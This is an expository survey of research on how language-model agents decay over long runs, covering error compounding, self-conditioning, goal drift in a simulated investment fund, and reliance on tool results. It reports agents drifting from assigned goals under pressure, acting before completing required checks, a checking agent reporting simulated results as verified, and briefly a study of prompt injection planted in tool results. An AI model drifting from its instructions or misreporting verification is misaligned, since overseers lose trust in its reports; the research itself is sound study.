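An agent may have to take hundreds of steps, most of which depend on earlier ones. Long runs would therefore fail more often than short ones even if the model never got worse along the way. A test of whether the model does get worse has to account for the failures expected from the number of steps alone.

### Compounding and decay

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and any mistake ruins the task. It completes 100 steps with probability 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. The errors compound, but the hundredth step is as reliable as the first. If the success rate per step instead falls evenly from 99 to 97 percent over the run, the agent completes the task about 13 percent of the time. The agent gets worse during the run only in the second case, but this can't be determined from the completion rate alone, because an agent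 with a constant 98 percent success rate per step would also finish about 13 percent of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, work out how far an agent can get at a constant rate. If p is the chance of getting one step right and s is the chance of finishing the whole task, the length it can manage is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9 percent, the task can be about 693 steps long. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never repairs one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats it as a baseline, because real agents sometimes recover and one error can make another more likely. It reports that GPT-4's edits in a coding agent eventually succeeded 90.5 percent of the time, but only 57.2 percent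 of the time after a failed edit. This drop could occur even if the failed edits did no damage, because difficult edits are more likely to fail both the first time and later.

Differences between tasks can hide decay, too. Suppose an agent has an error rate of 0.1 percent per step on half its tasks and 3 percent on the other half, and neither rate changes. Among runs that are still free of errors, the average error rate falls from 1.55 percent at the first step to about 0.25 percent after 100 steps, because nearly all the remaining runs are on the easier tasks. The agent therefore seems to improve. An agent that was slowly getting worse could look steady for the same reason.

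*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026; not the Zhao who studied biographies) shows that this affects the well-known time-horizon curves from the evaluator METR, which plot an agent's success against the time a person needs for each task. The researcher Ord first read these curves as showing a constant failure rate, then concluded in 2026 that the rate declines as a task goes on. Zhao proves that the same curve can come from failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task.

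*Beyond pass@1* (2026) analyzes 23,392 runs by ten models and reaches the opposite conclusion, that success falls faster than a constant rate predicts because errors cluster. Average success was 76.3 percent on short tasks, 59.8 percent on medium ones, 50.5 percent on long ones and 52.1 percent on very long ones. These figures have the same weakness, because the longer tasks were different tasks from the shorter ones. Success also stops falling at the longest length, where accelerating decay should be clearest.

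### A test with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues avoid these problems by scoring every step of one very simple task. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn the user names a word, and the model adds its number to a running total and replies with only the new total. The model only has to execute, since the user supplies the plan and the dictionary supplies the knowledge. If the user names "alarm" (88) and then "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and then 57.

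Each update to the total is scored on its own. If the model wrongly replies 59 instead of 57 and the next word is worth −64, then −5 counts as a correct update, although the true total is −7. An old mistake therefore doesn't automatically make later turns wrong, and a falling score means the model is making new mistakes more often.

The Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and all but the two smallest got the first turn right nearly every time. Larger models lasted longer, but even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of a run with no errors fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on, so errors became more frequent as well as accumulating.

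The decay might come from the longer context or from the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when the history had no errors, accuracy was lower than at the first turn, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Length can't explain this further drop, called self-conditioning, because the histories were equally long.

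Larger models coped better with length but not with errors. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a clean history, but they got worse as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest a link to in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its context. A history of wrong totals contains examples where the answer doesn't follow from the dictionary, and a model that is good at learning from examples will learn from those too.

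That would make imitation the cause and lower reliance on the source the result, but the experiment doesn't measure reliance. Measuring it would require changing a word's value in the dictionary, keeping the history fixed, and comparing how far the next total moved after a clean history and after a flawed one. Another of their tests makes a general loss of access to the dictionary unlikely, because models that only had to look up each word, without keeping a total, stayed almost perfect over long runs. The models also got slowly worse at adding numbers that the user supplied directly, without a dictionary, so some of the decay comes from keeping track of the total.

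### Reasoning first, and forgetting the past

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in Qwen3's thinking models, which had been trained to reason with reinforcement learning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking Gemma3 models to think step by step did not remove it. One possible reason is the difference in training. Another is that the software deleted the thinking models' earlier reasoning from the history. The Gemma3 models' reasoning had to be kept because they stopped reasoning without it.

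The thinking models' reasoning did not refer to their earlier totals, which suggests that they recalculated from the words and the dictionary. This is hard to reconcile with the scoring rule, which would mark a recalculated total wrong whenever the previous total was false. In the image-swap test described earlier, reasoning models did worst of all. This may be because the model in that test was partway through an argument for the wrong answer, while here each turn started a new line of reasoning. Reasoning may therefore protect a model from being misled by its earlier answers, but not by the argument it is currently making.

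Sinha and colleagues report on other fixes in their appendix. Telling models to check the previous total before continuing helped Gemma3 at first, but the checks soon filled its context. Qwen3's thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking. Majority voting over several answers helped only a little.

Deleting older turns worked better, and Gemma3-12B became more accurate as the software kept fewer turns. The task suits this method unusually well because the model needs only the latest total and the next word. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) takes the idea further by splitting a disk-moving puzzle into single steps for separate agents. The error rate per step stayed stable as the puzzle grew. Decay over a long task is therefore avoidable, at least when someone can write down everything the next step requires.

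### The model's own errors, or just more text

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks by reading annotated records of failed runs. They estimate that failures resembling self-conditioning make up about 20 percent of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 48 percent on ALFWorld (household chores in a text-based world) and 33 percent on WebShop (purchases from a simulated store). In one case, a shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. They caution that judging whether a step was correct is subjective in these tasks. An agent may also repeat itself because it can't find a better action, so repetition in a failed run isn't good evidence that an earlier error caused a later one.

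Several studies from 2026 test the cause more directly. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), a small code model scored 6.1 points lower when it saw its own failed program than when it tried again from the original prompt. Adding a similar amount of code from solved examples of other problems did not lower the score, which is evidence against dilution as the cause. The harm from seeing the failed program disappeared at 7 billion parameters.

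*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small agents became more likely to repeat a tool call after it failed. If the error message quoted the call, so that the call appeared twice, repeating it became about twice as likely (an increase of 0.71 nats). A second failure of the same call raised the effect by 3.33 nats. The wording of the call mattered much more than the message about what had gone wrong, so the agents seem to have been copying the call rather than misunderstanding the evidence.

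Models can also copy an error they did not make. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open models on multiple-choice science questions, with a wrong answer placed in the context and attributed to either the user or the model. More than 75 percent of the models' wrong choices matched the wrong answer they had seen. With four options, random mistakes would match about a third of the time.

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) again tested Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off, this time on a 400-step bookkeeping task that included numbering each record. The model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one number in the model's history to 10 more than the true count, and in all 20 runs the model continued from the false number and never corrected it. When a message before each new record stated the true count, the model returned to it in all 20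 runs, usually at the next step. The model was instructed to keep counting, so continuing from the previous number was reasonable. The test shows that the model had been taking the count from its own text and readily used an outside source when given one.

However, errors in the history don't explain all decay. In the same task, the model had to recognize records it had seen before, and its error rate rose from 0.19 to 1.1 percent per step after step 200. The error rate still rose when Serval counted only steps with an error-free history, though this left only five late errors on each of two machines.

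Zhao's experiments show another kind of decline, one that can occur without earlier errors. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on, worked through chains of small calculations using numbers listed in the prompt. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when those were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. Most of the difference came from the longer lists in the prompt, and asking for more answers added little. In a repeat with the model's recommended settings, most of the gap appeared in steps 19 to 24. Among runs with no mistakes in the first 18 steps, 1.8 percent went wrong in the next six in the short task and 13.4 percent in the long one.

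### Drifting away from an assigned goal

An agent's record can also lead it to depart from its instructions. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt set a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies the fund owned, and every stock served either that goal or the competing goal of profit. News stories and emails from investors encouraged the agent to pursue the competing goal but never ordered it to. The main drift score is the share of the budget that the agent invested in stocks serving its assigned goal when it faced no pressure, minus the share it invested in them during the test.

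Pressure alone caused considerable drift when the goal was stated briefly and much less when it was stated emphatically. In a harder second test, the agent had to pursue profit for between 2 and 64 steps as a means to its real goal, then switch back to cutting emissions. Drift grew with the length of the profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always bought the right stocks, and its only failure was not selling enough of the old ones after 64 steps under pressure.

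Arike and colleagues then tried to find out what it was about the first phase that caused the drift:

- **Distance.** They replaced the whole phase with one repeated token, filling the same length. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, so distance from the instruction explains little.
- **A full portfolio.** They kept the stocks but emptied the context. Drift no longer grew with the length of the phase.
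- **Patterns.** They replaced the agent's own messages with random strings and kept the user's messages. Drift rose with the number of these examples.
- **Another model's history.** GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's record, and Claude drifted more when it continued from GPT-4o mini's, but most of these differences weren't statistically significant.

They conclude that models become more prone to pattern-matching deeper in the context, and call the evidence from the random strings "only suggestive". That caution seems right, because an agent that copies random strings can't call its tools, so it gets the worst possible drift score without having adopted another goal. Depth and the number of examples also rise together in this design, so the model might become more suggestible as the context grows, or it might be equally suggestible throughout and simply see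 more examples. The first two tests are more convincing because together they suggest that the drift came from the record's content rather than its length.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. The models hardly drifted in 30 steps under pressure alone. When they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and the ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted its behavior, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the goal. In a longer test with a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to it. The effect depends on the task, as it was weaker in a simulated emergency room. Each condition had only 5 or 10 runs.

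Another of their tests nearly measures reliance, but on an instruction rather than a source. After a model had pursued profit for 15 steps, they changed the goal in the system prompt to cutting emissions and left the model's record of those steps unchanged. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit, although Claude usually switched when it could reason first. For the models that didn't switch, the record outweighed an instruction that was still in the context. Attention measurements suggest something similar. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026), models' attention to their own earlier responses kept growing over a run, while attention to the user's input stayed roughly stable.

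### How fast success falls, and what pruning does

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026, a separate paper from the one on formatting rules) measured success at different task lengths for nine models, most of them small or old by current standards. Three tasks involved following a series of updates, for example to account balances. In the fourth, the agent used a tool to follow a hidden chain in which each point revealed only the next. Mittal reports that success compounds as r^H, where r is the reliability of one step and H is the number of steps. This formula fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

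The hidden chain fits it poorly. The fourth column assumes a constant failure rate, so doubling the length squares the success rate.

| Model | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps at a constant rate | 16 steps, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
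| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.33 |

The three largest models fell faster than compounding predicts, Qwen2.5-72B by far the most. Qwen2.5-7B improved with length, which no account of decay explains. All the scores are multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from about 15 runs, and only the biggest gaps are informative.

Mittal's direct evidence of decay is that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. But the paper also reports that agents rarely recovered from an error. If one wrong balance makes every later balance wrong, average accuracy falls during a run even when the chance of a new mistake is constant. Scoring each update separately, as Sinha and colleagues did, would show whether new mistakes become more likely. Mittal's forecasts for real workloads are also unreliable. They give a success rate of 0.42 over 8 steps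 at a reliability of 0.61 per step, but the compounding law gives 0.61^8, or about 0.02.

Mittal ran the three update tasks in three ways to separate the effect of the number of steps from that of context length. The agent received one update per turn with the full history, one update per turn with a shortened history and a carried-over record of the current state, or all the updates in a single message. With each doubling of length, the log-odds of success fell by 0.44 under the full history, 0.69 under the shortened one, and 0.40 under the single message. The full history gave the best results at every length.

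Mittal concludes that the decline is driven by the number of steps, not the length of the context. The single-message result suggests that spreading the work over many turns isn't the problem. The result for shortened histories is harder to interpret, because shortening removes information as well as tokens. It shows that the deleted text was useful, but length could still do some harm too, as Du and colleagues found when they added filler.

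This also explains why deleting old turns helped in Sinha and colleagues' test and hurt in Mittal's. In Sinha's test, the latest total made the earlier ones redundant, but Mittal's agent needed several balances, and its earlier work may have held the only clear account of how it reached them. Pruning an agent's own text can make it more dependent on whatever is left, because the deleted text could have exposed a mistake in the record it carries forward.

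### Cleaning the record while the error remains

If agents imitate a flawed record, correcting the record should help. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested this on two more recent models, gpt-5.5 and claude-sonnet-5. They stopped agents at 319 points where one had entered a wrong value in a grid it was filling, such as the wrong meal in a weekly plan. They edited the history but not the grid, and had a model continue the task. They scored the model by the share of the next few unfinished or wrong entries that ended up right.

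With the history unedited, the models got 50 percent of these entries right. When the researchers rewrote the mistake so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value, accuracy dropped to 44 percent. When they left the mistake visible and added a user message that pointed it out and gave the correct value, accuracy rose to 66 percent, compared with 51 percent for an empty message of the same length.

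Copying can't explain this, because the rewritten history showed the right value in the agent's own words and still made things worse. The models probably used the history to judge what remained to be done, and skipped an entry that it listed as finished. That explains only part of the loss, though, because most of it fell on other entries. The message and the rewritten action also differed in source as well as truth, since the message came from the user and the action from the agent. User messages were also much more effective than the model's own text in the image-swap test. In addition, 71 percent of the runs used up their limit of 24 steps, so some might have recovered with more steps.

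These results are compatible with the earlier ones, which mostly concern small models or models that answered without reasoning. There is good evidence that those models imitate their past errors. The newer agents treated their record as evidence, which is usually sensible but does harm when the record is false.

A second experiment changed a tool result instead. Pakhomov and colleagues stopped agents just after they had tried to write to a database, and varied both whether the write had happened and whether the tool reported success. When the write had not happened, a false report of success lowered the share of tasks completed from 45 to 28 percent. In tasks where the write had added a row, claude-sonnet-5 added the row again in 51 percent of runs after a false report of failure, but in only 4 percent after a true report of success.

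## Whether an agent's actions follow its tool results

A false report of failure can make an agent repeat a write that had already succeeded, so at least some tool results change what agents do in the middle of a run. Unlike most of the sources discussed so far, tool results keep arriving during the run, so an agent that hardly uses a document from the start may still respond to a result it has just received. The main evidence comes from six 2026 studies. Four withhold, alter or replace tool results, and two delete the agent's own reasoning but leave the results in place.

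### Acting without the decisive record

An agent asked to refund a duplicate charge can refund the right charge for the right amount without checking that it was a duplicate. A test that looks only at the final state of the account would count this as a success, but the benchmark in *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) counts it as a failure. Each of the benchmark's 656 cases, in areas such as customer service and health care, lists the facts an agent must establish before it acts, and a program searches the record of tool calls for those facts. Looking up charge C1 doesn't support a refund of charge C2, even if the amounts match.

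The study tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each in two harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step). Overall success ranged from 37.7 to 67.2 percent across the ten combinations of model and harness. In cases that called for a single action, the agents that acted did so before completing the required checks 37 to 67 percent of the time. When they completed the checks first, nine of the ten combinations succeeded at least 93 percent of the time, so most of these agents could use the evidence once they had it.

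They could usually recognize a supported action, too. Lin and colleagues gave three of the combinations 100 of these cases with all the evidence and a proposed action, and the agents judged 95 to 99 percent correctly. When the same agents had to work through the cases themselves, they succeeded in 28 to 52 percent. That gap exaggerates the difference between judging and acting, because the agents also had to find the evidence and compose the action. In a control that supplied the proposed action for both tasks and included invalid ones, seven combinations scored 5 to 22 points higher at judging than at acting, and an eighth scored higher at acting.

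A log of what an agent looked up isn't enough to tell whether it would have acted differently without that information. Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable in 43 single-action cases and three of the combinations. The agents had acted in 84 to 98 percent of the cases with the record in place, and in about half without it. In 22 of the cases, the researchers also altered a record so that it ruled the action out, which lowered the rate of acting by 55 to 70 points. So the evidence had a large effect, but the agents often acted without a fact they needed. In 65 of the 66 runs in which an agent acted without the record, the agent had called the tool that should have returned it, although it may not have asked for that record or noticed that the record was missing.

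The researchers then changed how the agent learned that the record was missing. The table gives the number of cases, out of 43, in which each agent acted without it.

| Model | No change | Tool responses supplied in advance | Requester vouches for the record | General warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 23 | 18 | 6 | 21 |
| GLM-5.2 | 20 | 14 | 10 | 20 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 23 | 13 | 6 | 21 |

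In the fourth column, the requester falsely said that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. This made all three agents much less likely to act, which is surprising because the claim might be expected to encourage them. A general warning that missing evidence doesn't mean an action is safe had no clear effect. Lin and colleagues conclude that agents respond more to a requester's conflicting claim than to the absence of evidence, but they don't establish why. Possibly the claim draws attention to the particular record that is missing, in which case a neutral mention of the record should have the same effect.

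Lin and colleagues say they measure observable support, not what the model internally relied on. The interventions don't measure reliance in the strict sense either, because each agent started the task afresh, without a fixed prefix. The altered cases also end after one action. The researchers suggest a natural next step, which is to vary the evidence before each action in a longer workflow. That would be much closer to a test of decay.

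### Wrong results that look normal

A tool can also return a wrong result. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, inserted one fault into each run of six models on 24 tasks. Some faults produced an explicit error, such as a timeout. Others changed the content without any sign of an error, for example by raising or lowering a number by 20 to 60 percent. A separate language model, which didn't know where the faults were, then read the agent's next message and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

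The agents reported a problem in 91.3 percent of runs with an explicit error and 58.8 percent of runs with a wrong value. Even the lower figure overstates how well they detected faults, because they also reported a problem in 26.8 percent of runs with no inserted fault. Reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families, though they changed their plans more often. Telling an agent to check each result made no difference.

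An agent that books the wrong flight because a tool returned the wrong price has relied on its source completely. It didn't compare the price with everything else it knows, but failing to notice a wrong value is not a sign of low reliance.

Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, directly measured how a wrong tool result affects an agent's next action. They replayed customer-service runs for an online shop with the earlier text held fixed, altered one tool result, and recorded the probabilities that Qwen3-8B gave to its 17 possible next actions. An error message mostly pushed the model toward rereading the order. A false order status, such as "delivered" for an order still on its way, changed the model's preferred action at 15 points, either immediately or in the next few steps. Nine of those changes were toward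 an action that alters the shop's records, and none were toward a tool that would have exposed the error.

The effect depended on what the false value implied. A false payment identifier never changed the preferred action, even though the correct identifier was usually visible earlier in the context. Measured reliance can therefore be high for one field of a tool result and close to zero for another, so any single figure for "reliance on tools" is doubtful.

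### Judging a source useless and using it anyway

An agent can also recognize that its evidence is useless and continue anyway. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents a search tool, a limit of eight actions, and questions that required two facts from a set of ten paragraphs. (The Zhang and colleagues behind *TriggerBench* are a different group.) In some runs the tool failed and returned paragraphs from other questions. After each result, the researchers copied the conversation, asked the model in the copy whether the result was useful or useless, and discarded the copy so that the question couldn't influence the run.

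Every model whose judgments the researchers recorded called the failing tool's results useless 97 to 100 percent of the time, but most kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped to answer on at most 7 percent of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and stopped on one of them. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it was right on 114.

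To find out what does make agents stop, Zhang and colleagues compared two kinds of history at the same step:

Δ = P(answers now | every result so far was useless) − P(answers now | the latest result was useless but an earlier one was useful)

Comparing histories at the same step matters because a run of failures gets longer over time. Δ would be positive for an agent that kept count of its failures, but zero for one that always answered at its sixth step, even though that agent would appear to be responding to a long run of failures. For the four open models working unaided, Δ was between −0.11 and −0.02. An agent that has found something useful has a reason to answer, which could make Δ negative. When Zhang and colleagues allowed for this in the three smaller models, each further useless result still left the chance of answering almost unchanged.

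Giving the agents more information changed when they stopped, mostly without making them respond to the evidence. When told their action limit, the smaller models tended to stop only at the last permitted action, even when the limit was doubled to sixteen. Showing them a running count of useless results didn't help. When told to answer after five useless results in a row, two of the four open models partly followed the evidence. Turning on a reasoning mode made Qwen3-32B stop early whatever the tool returned. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose stopping partly followed the evidence without help, but it still used up its limit on 45 percent of the questions where the five-result rule would have applied.

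Taking the decision away from the model worked. After an agent judged five results in a row useless, the harness removed every option except answering. This rule makes Δ positive by construction, so the change in average success is more informative. Success rose by 0.03 to 0.10 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. The quality of the agents' judgments explains only part of the gain. A signal that called results useless just as often, but at random steps, did only 0.01 to 0.03 worse, and a simple program that counted words shared with the question did about as well as the agents' own judgments. For several of the models, stating the limit in the prompt raised success by as much as the rule did, but led to more searches.

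Stopping in this test meant answering from memory, which is safe only when the model's memory is good. The original prompt didn't mention the limit or say that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so some persistence was reasonable. The gap between judgment and action exists from the start of the runs, before a long prefix could have caused it, but eight steps are too few to show whether it widens over time.

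### Fresh reasoning and old notes

In the search test, the right action depended on adding up several results. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, studied a similar task in which they could check every step. An agent has to move unlocked log files into an archive and must never touch a locked file. The first message lists every lock. From time to time, a background job flips one lock and announces which file it flipped, but not the new setting. The agent has to work out the current setting from the history, which always stays in its context. For example, a file that starts out locked and is flipped twice is locked again.

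The researchers varied whether the model reasoned before each command and whether its earlier reasoning stayed in the context. The table shows what percentage of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule.

| Condition | 8-turn runs | 16-turn runs |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 22.8 | 28.5 |
| Fresh reasoning, old reasoning deleted | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| Fresh reasoning, old reasoning kept | 1.4 | 1.7 |

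In the short runs, nearly all of the improvement came from fresh reasoning. Keeping the old reasoning helped by another half point, which could be chance. Qwen3.5-9B showed the same pattern, but with less precise estimates. In the longer runs, which used only Qwen3-8B, keeping the old reasoning lowered the rate by about 3 points (95 percent interval 0.6 to 5.1). Reconstructing the locks from scratch takes more work as the history grows, which may explain why the old reasoning helped more in these runs.

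Notes also helped when the model had to act without reasoning, as long as they were still true. Mouseli and Moayedi took 75 moments at which the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, then added a message from the environment saying it was now locked. Acting without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 cases when its notes were in the context and in 10 when they weren't, so the outdated notes made it more likely to act against the newer message.

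This is a clean test of reliance because the earlier text was identical with and without the announcement. On a scale where 0 means no net response and 1 means that every decision changed in the right direction, Qwen3-8B scored 0.07 without fresh reasoning and 0.33 with it, while Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.11 and 0.31. Even with fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B still moved the locked file in 21 of the 75 cases. The model was probably confusing one flip of the lock with another, since the same file's lock had flipped before in all 21 cases and numbering the announcements roughly halved the errors.

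The researchers then swapped the reasoning between pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file started out locked. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when given its own reasoning, but it did so in 43 of 114 pairs when given reasoning from the unlocked version. In at most two pairs, switching the history while keeping the reasoning the same changed whether the model moved the file.

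By the strict definition, the agent hardly relied on its tool results when it acted. The tool results still determined the action, because the model had just used them to write the reasoning. Measured reliance would drop from high to almost none once the reasoning was written, so comparing an agent's reliance at step 5 and step 50 requires measuring both before the reasoning or both after it.

This seems to conflict with the search test, in which agents wrote that a result was irrelevant and then searched again. The explanation may be that actions follow the plan the reasoning arrives at more than the facts it mentions on the way, so an agent that calls a result irrelevant but then plans another search will search. Two further results suggest this. When Mouseli and Moayedi edited the statements about locks in a finished piece of reasoning and nothing else, the decision to move the file changed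 in only one pair. On a set of saved histories, an accurate table of every lock, placed just before the command, cut Qwen3-8B's violations from 49 to 32 percent of attempts, whereas the model's own reasoning cut them to 6 percent.

The environment is tiny, and both models are small and come from one developer. The most important limitation for long runs is that the history always stays in context, so an agent can reread its tool results and loses little when its notes disappear.

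### When the agent's own text is the only copy

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, deleted the reasoning of an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash during longer and more realistic tasks, such as office work and programming. In one test, they stopped an office task partway, removed some or all of the agent's past reasoning but kept its actions and tool results, and let it continue. With all its reasoning in place, the agent scored 0.872 on a set of automatic checks. It scored the same with only the latest piece of reasoning, 0.760 with everything except the latest piece, and 0.675 with none.

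So the loss came from text the agent had written recently and not yet acted on. In another test, the researchers deleted the agent's reasoning after it had written the relevant code to disk, and the score stayed at 0.759. The agent also relied on error messages it had not yet acted on. When it could see an error it had just received, it went straight to editing the code in all nine runs. When the researchers hid the message, it ran the command again in all nine and got the same error.

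These scores come with no case counts, and the size of the loss is uncertain. In a second experiment on an office task, deleting all the reasoning lowered the score from the same 0.872 to 0.815. The agent also wrote about four times as much new reasoning, presumably to work out again what it had lost. Deleting the old reasoning after the code was on disk did not harm the result, but the agent still wrote two and a half times as much new reasoning, which took more computation.

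Over 80 whole tasks, however, deleting each piece of reasoning after its action raised the average score from 0.627 to 0.718. Much of that gain came from security tasks, where deleting a random 5 percent of the reasoning also raised the score by 20 points. So small a deletion seems unlikely to help that much by clearing the context, so the unmodified agent's low score on those tasks may have another cause. On programming tasks, deleting all the reasoning made no difference. Over a whole task, the agent has many chances to save its work or reread things, whereas the mid-task test removes its reasoning when it may have done neither.

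Wang and colleagues also examined 265 moments in ordinary runs. When the agent had reached a conclusion that existed only in its reasoning, it went on to redo, extend or replan that reasoning 67.3 percent of the time, compared with 36.2 percent when the conclusion was already in a file or a tool result. Comparing moments within the same task reduces the difference to about 20 percentage points, with an interval from 1 to 37.

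Together, the two deletion studies explain when an agent should rely on its own text. Suppose an agent reads 30 invoices and works out that two of them are duplicates. No tool returned that conclusion, so it exists only in the agent's reasoning until the agent writes it to a file or acts on it. An agent that ignored its own text and used only its tool results would have to work it out again. In the file-lock task, redoing the reasoning took little work in an eight-turn run, so old reasoning added little. In the office task, redoing it took a lot of work, or the agent didn't manage it, and the score fell.

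As with the year in the company profile, relying on such notes does harm only if they were wrong to begin with or something has changed since. Saving a conclusion to disk keeps it from being lost but removes neither danger. A wrong value in a file can mislead an agent just as a wrong value in its reasoning can, and the file will look more authoritative.

### The missing test of early against late results

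A direct test of decay would place the same tool result early in one run and late in another, alter it in both, and compare how much the next action changes. No published experiment appears to have done this.

Studies that score whole runs can't isolate an agent's reliance on its tool results, because the score depends on much else. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) put faults such as missing or false data into tool results, and every model tested did worse on both sets of multi-turn tasks. The effect of a fault on the score also depends on its timing, since an agent has time to recover from an early fault, and a late one may arrive after the important decisions. In Kraishan's runs, wrong values appeared at a median of step 2 and missing tools at step 5, so the effect of timing can't be separated from that of the kind of fault. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection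 in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a security study of short runs, found that text planted in later tool results had less effect, but mainly because the agent had usually finished before reaching it.

*SSCBench* (2026) notes that two runs with the same fault and the same outcome can still differ in whether a later tool call contradicted the false result. An early fault leaves more time for such a contradiction to appear, so early faults could seem less harmful even if the agent relied on every result equally.

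Xu and colleagues' method provides most of what the test needs. It keeps the earlier text fixed and looks only at the next action, which avoids the problem of later contradictions. But they altered a result at only one point in each run, with one model in one kind of task. The same method could be used with an order lookup at call 5 and at call 55 of a long run, returning the true status once and a false one once at each point. The test should also vary whether the agent has already written down a status for that order. In the file-lock task, a single out-of-date note tripled the number of unsafe moves within eight turns, so a note that contradicts the new result might affect the agent's next action more than placing the lookup fifty calls later would.

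## When to trust an action taken late in an agent's run

Suppose a customer-service agent is about to refund a customer $240 at step 80 of a long run. It cites the company's policy, read at step 5, which allows refunds for purchases made within the last 30 days. It also cites an account summary it wrote at step 30, which lists a balance of $240 owed to the customer. The payment can't be reversed once it is sent. Should the agent send it?

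### Three ways the refund can be wrong

A balance the agent looked up earlier in its run may be out of date by the time it issues a refund. Suppose the balance was $240 at step 30, a human colleague paid back $90 of it at step 55, and the agent issues a refund at step 80 based on the original lookup. Everything the agent says still matches a tool result, so the trajectory contains no error. Unless a later tool result mentioned the payment, the only sign of a problem is the 50-step gap between the lookup and the refund.

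The summary may have been wrong when the agent wrote it. If the account tool returned $204 and the agent wrote down $240, both numbers are in the trajectory, and anyone who compares them can see the mistake.

An agent may also break a rule because the text it receives no longer includes it. Suppose the manager's first message said to ask before refunding more than $200. At step 60, the software replaced the early messages with a summary to save space, and the summary left this rule out. At step 80, the agent refunded more than $200 without asking. The rule was missing from the text the model received at that step, but only a saved copy of that text would show this. The full log still contains the rule, so someone reading it would conclude that the agent disobeyed.

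### Late actions and early mistakes

When a late action is wrong, the original mistake was often made much earlier. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traced each of 95 failed runs back to the first error that led to the failure. The median error came 18 percent of the way through the run, or at about step 14 of 80. In 72 percent of the runs, something in the trajectory contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. In one run, a checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the results as verified. A language model annotated the runs, and where human labels existed, it placed the error within one step of the human choice 59 percent of the time.

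*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. People marked the first mistake in each run, and a language model then sorted 6,967 mistakes into fresh errors and consequences of earlier ones. Fresh errors made up 58 percent of mistakes in the first third of a run and 39 percent in the last third.

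In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0 percent of the time after a correct step and 40.4 percent of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3 and 58.1 percent. Part of the increase after a wrong step comes from some tasks being harder than others. The figures also imply that wrong steps come in short bursts, averaging about 1.7 steps in software engineering and 2.4 in computer use.

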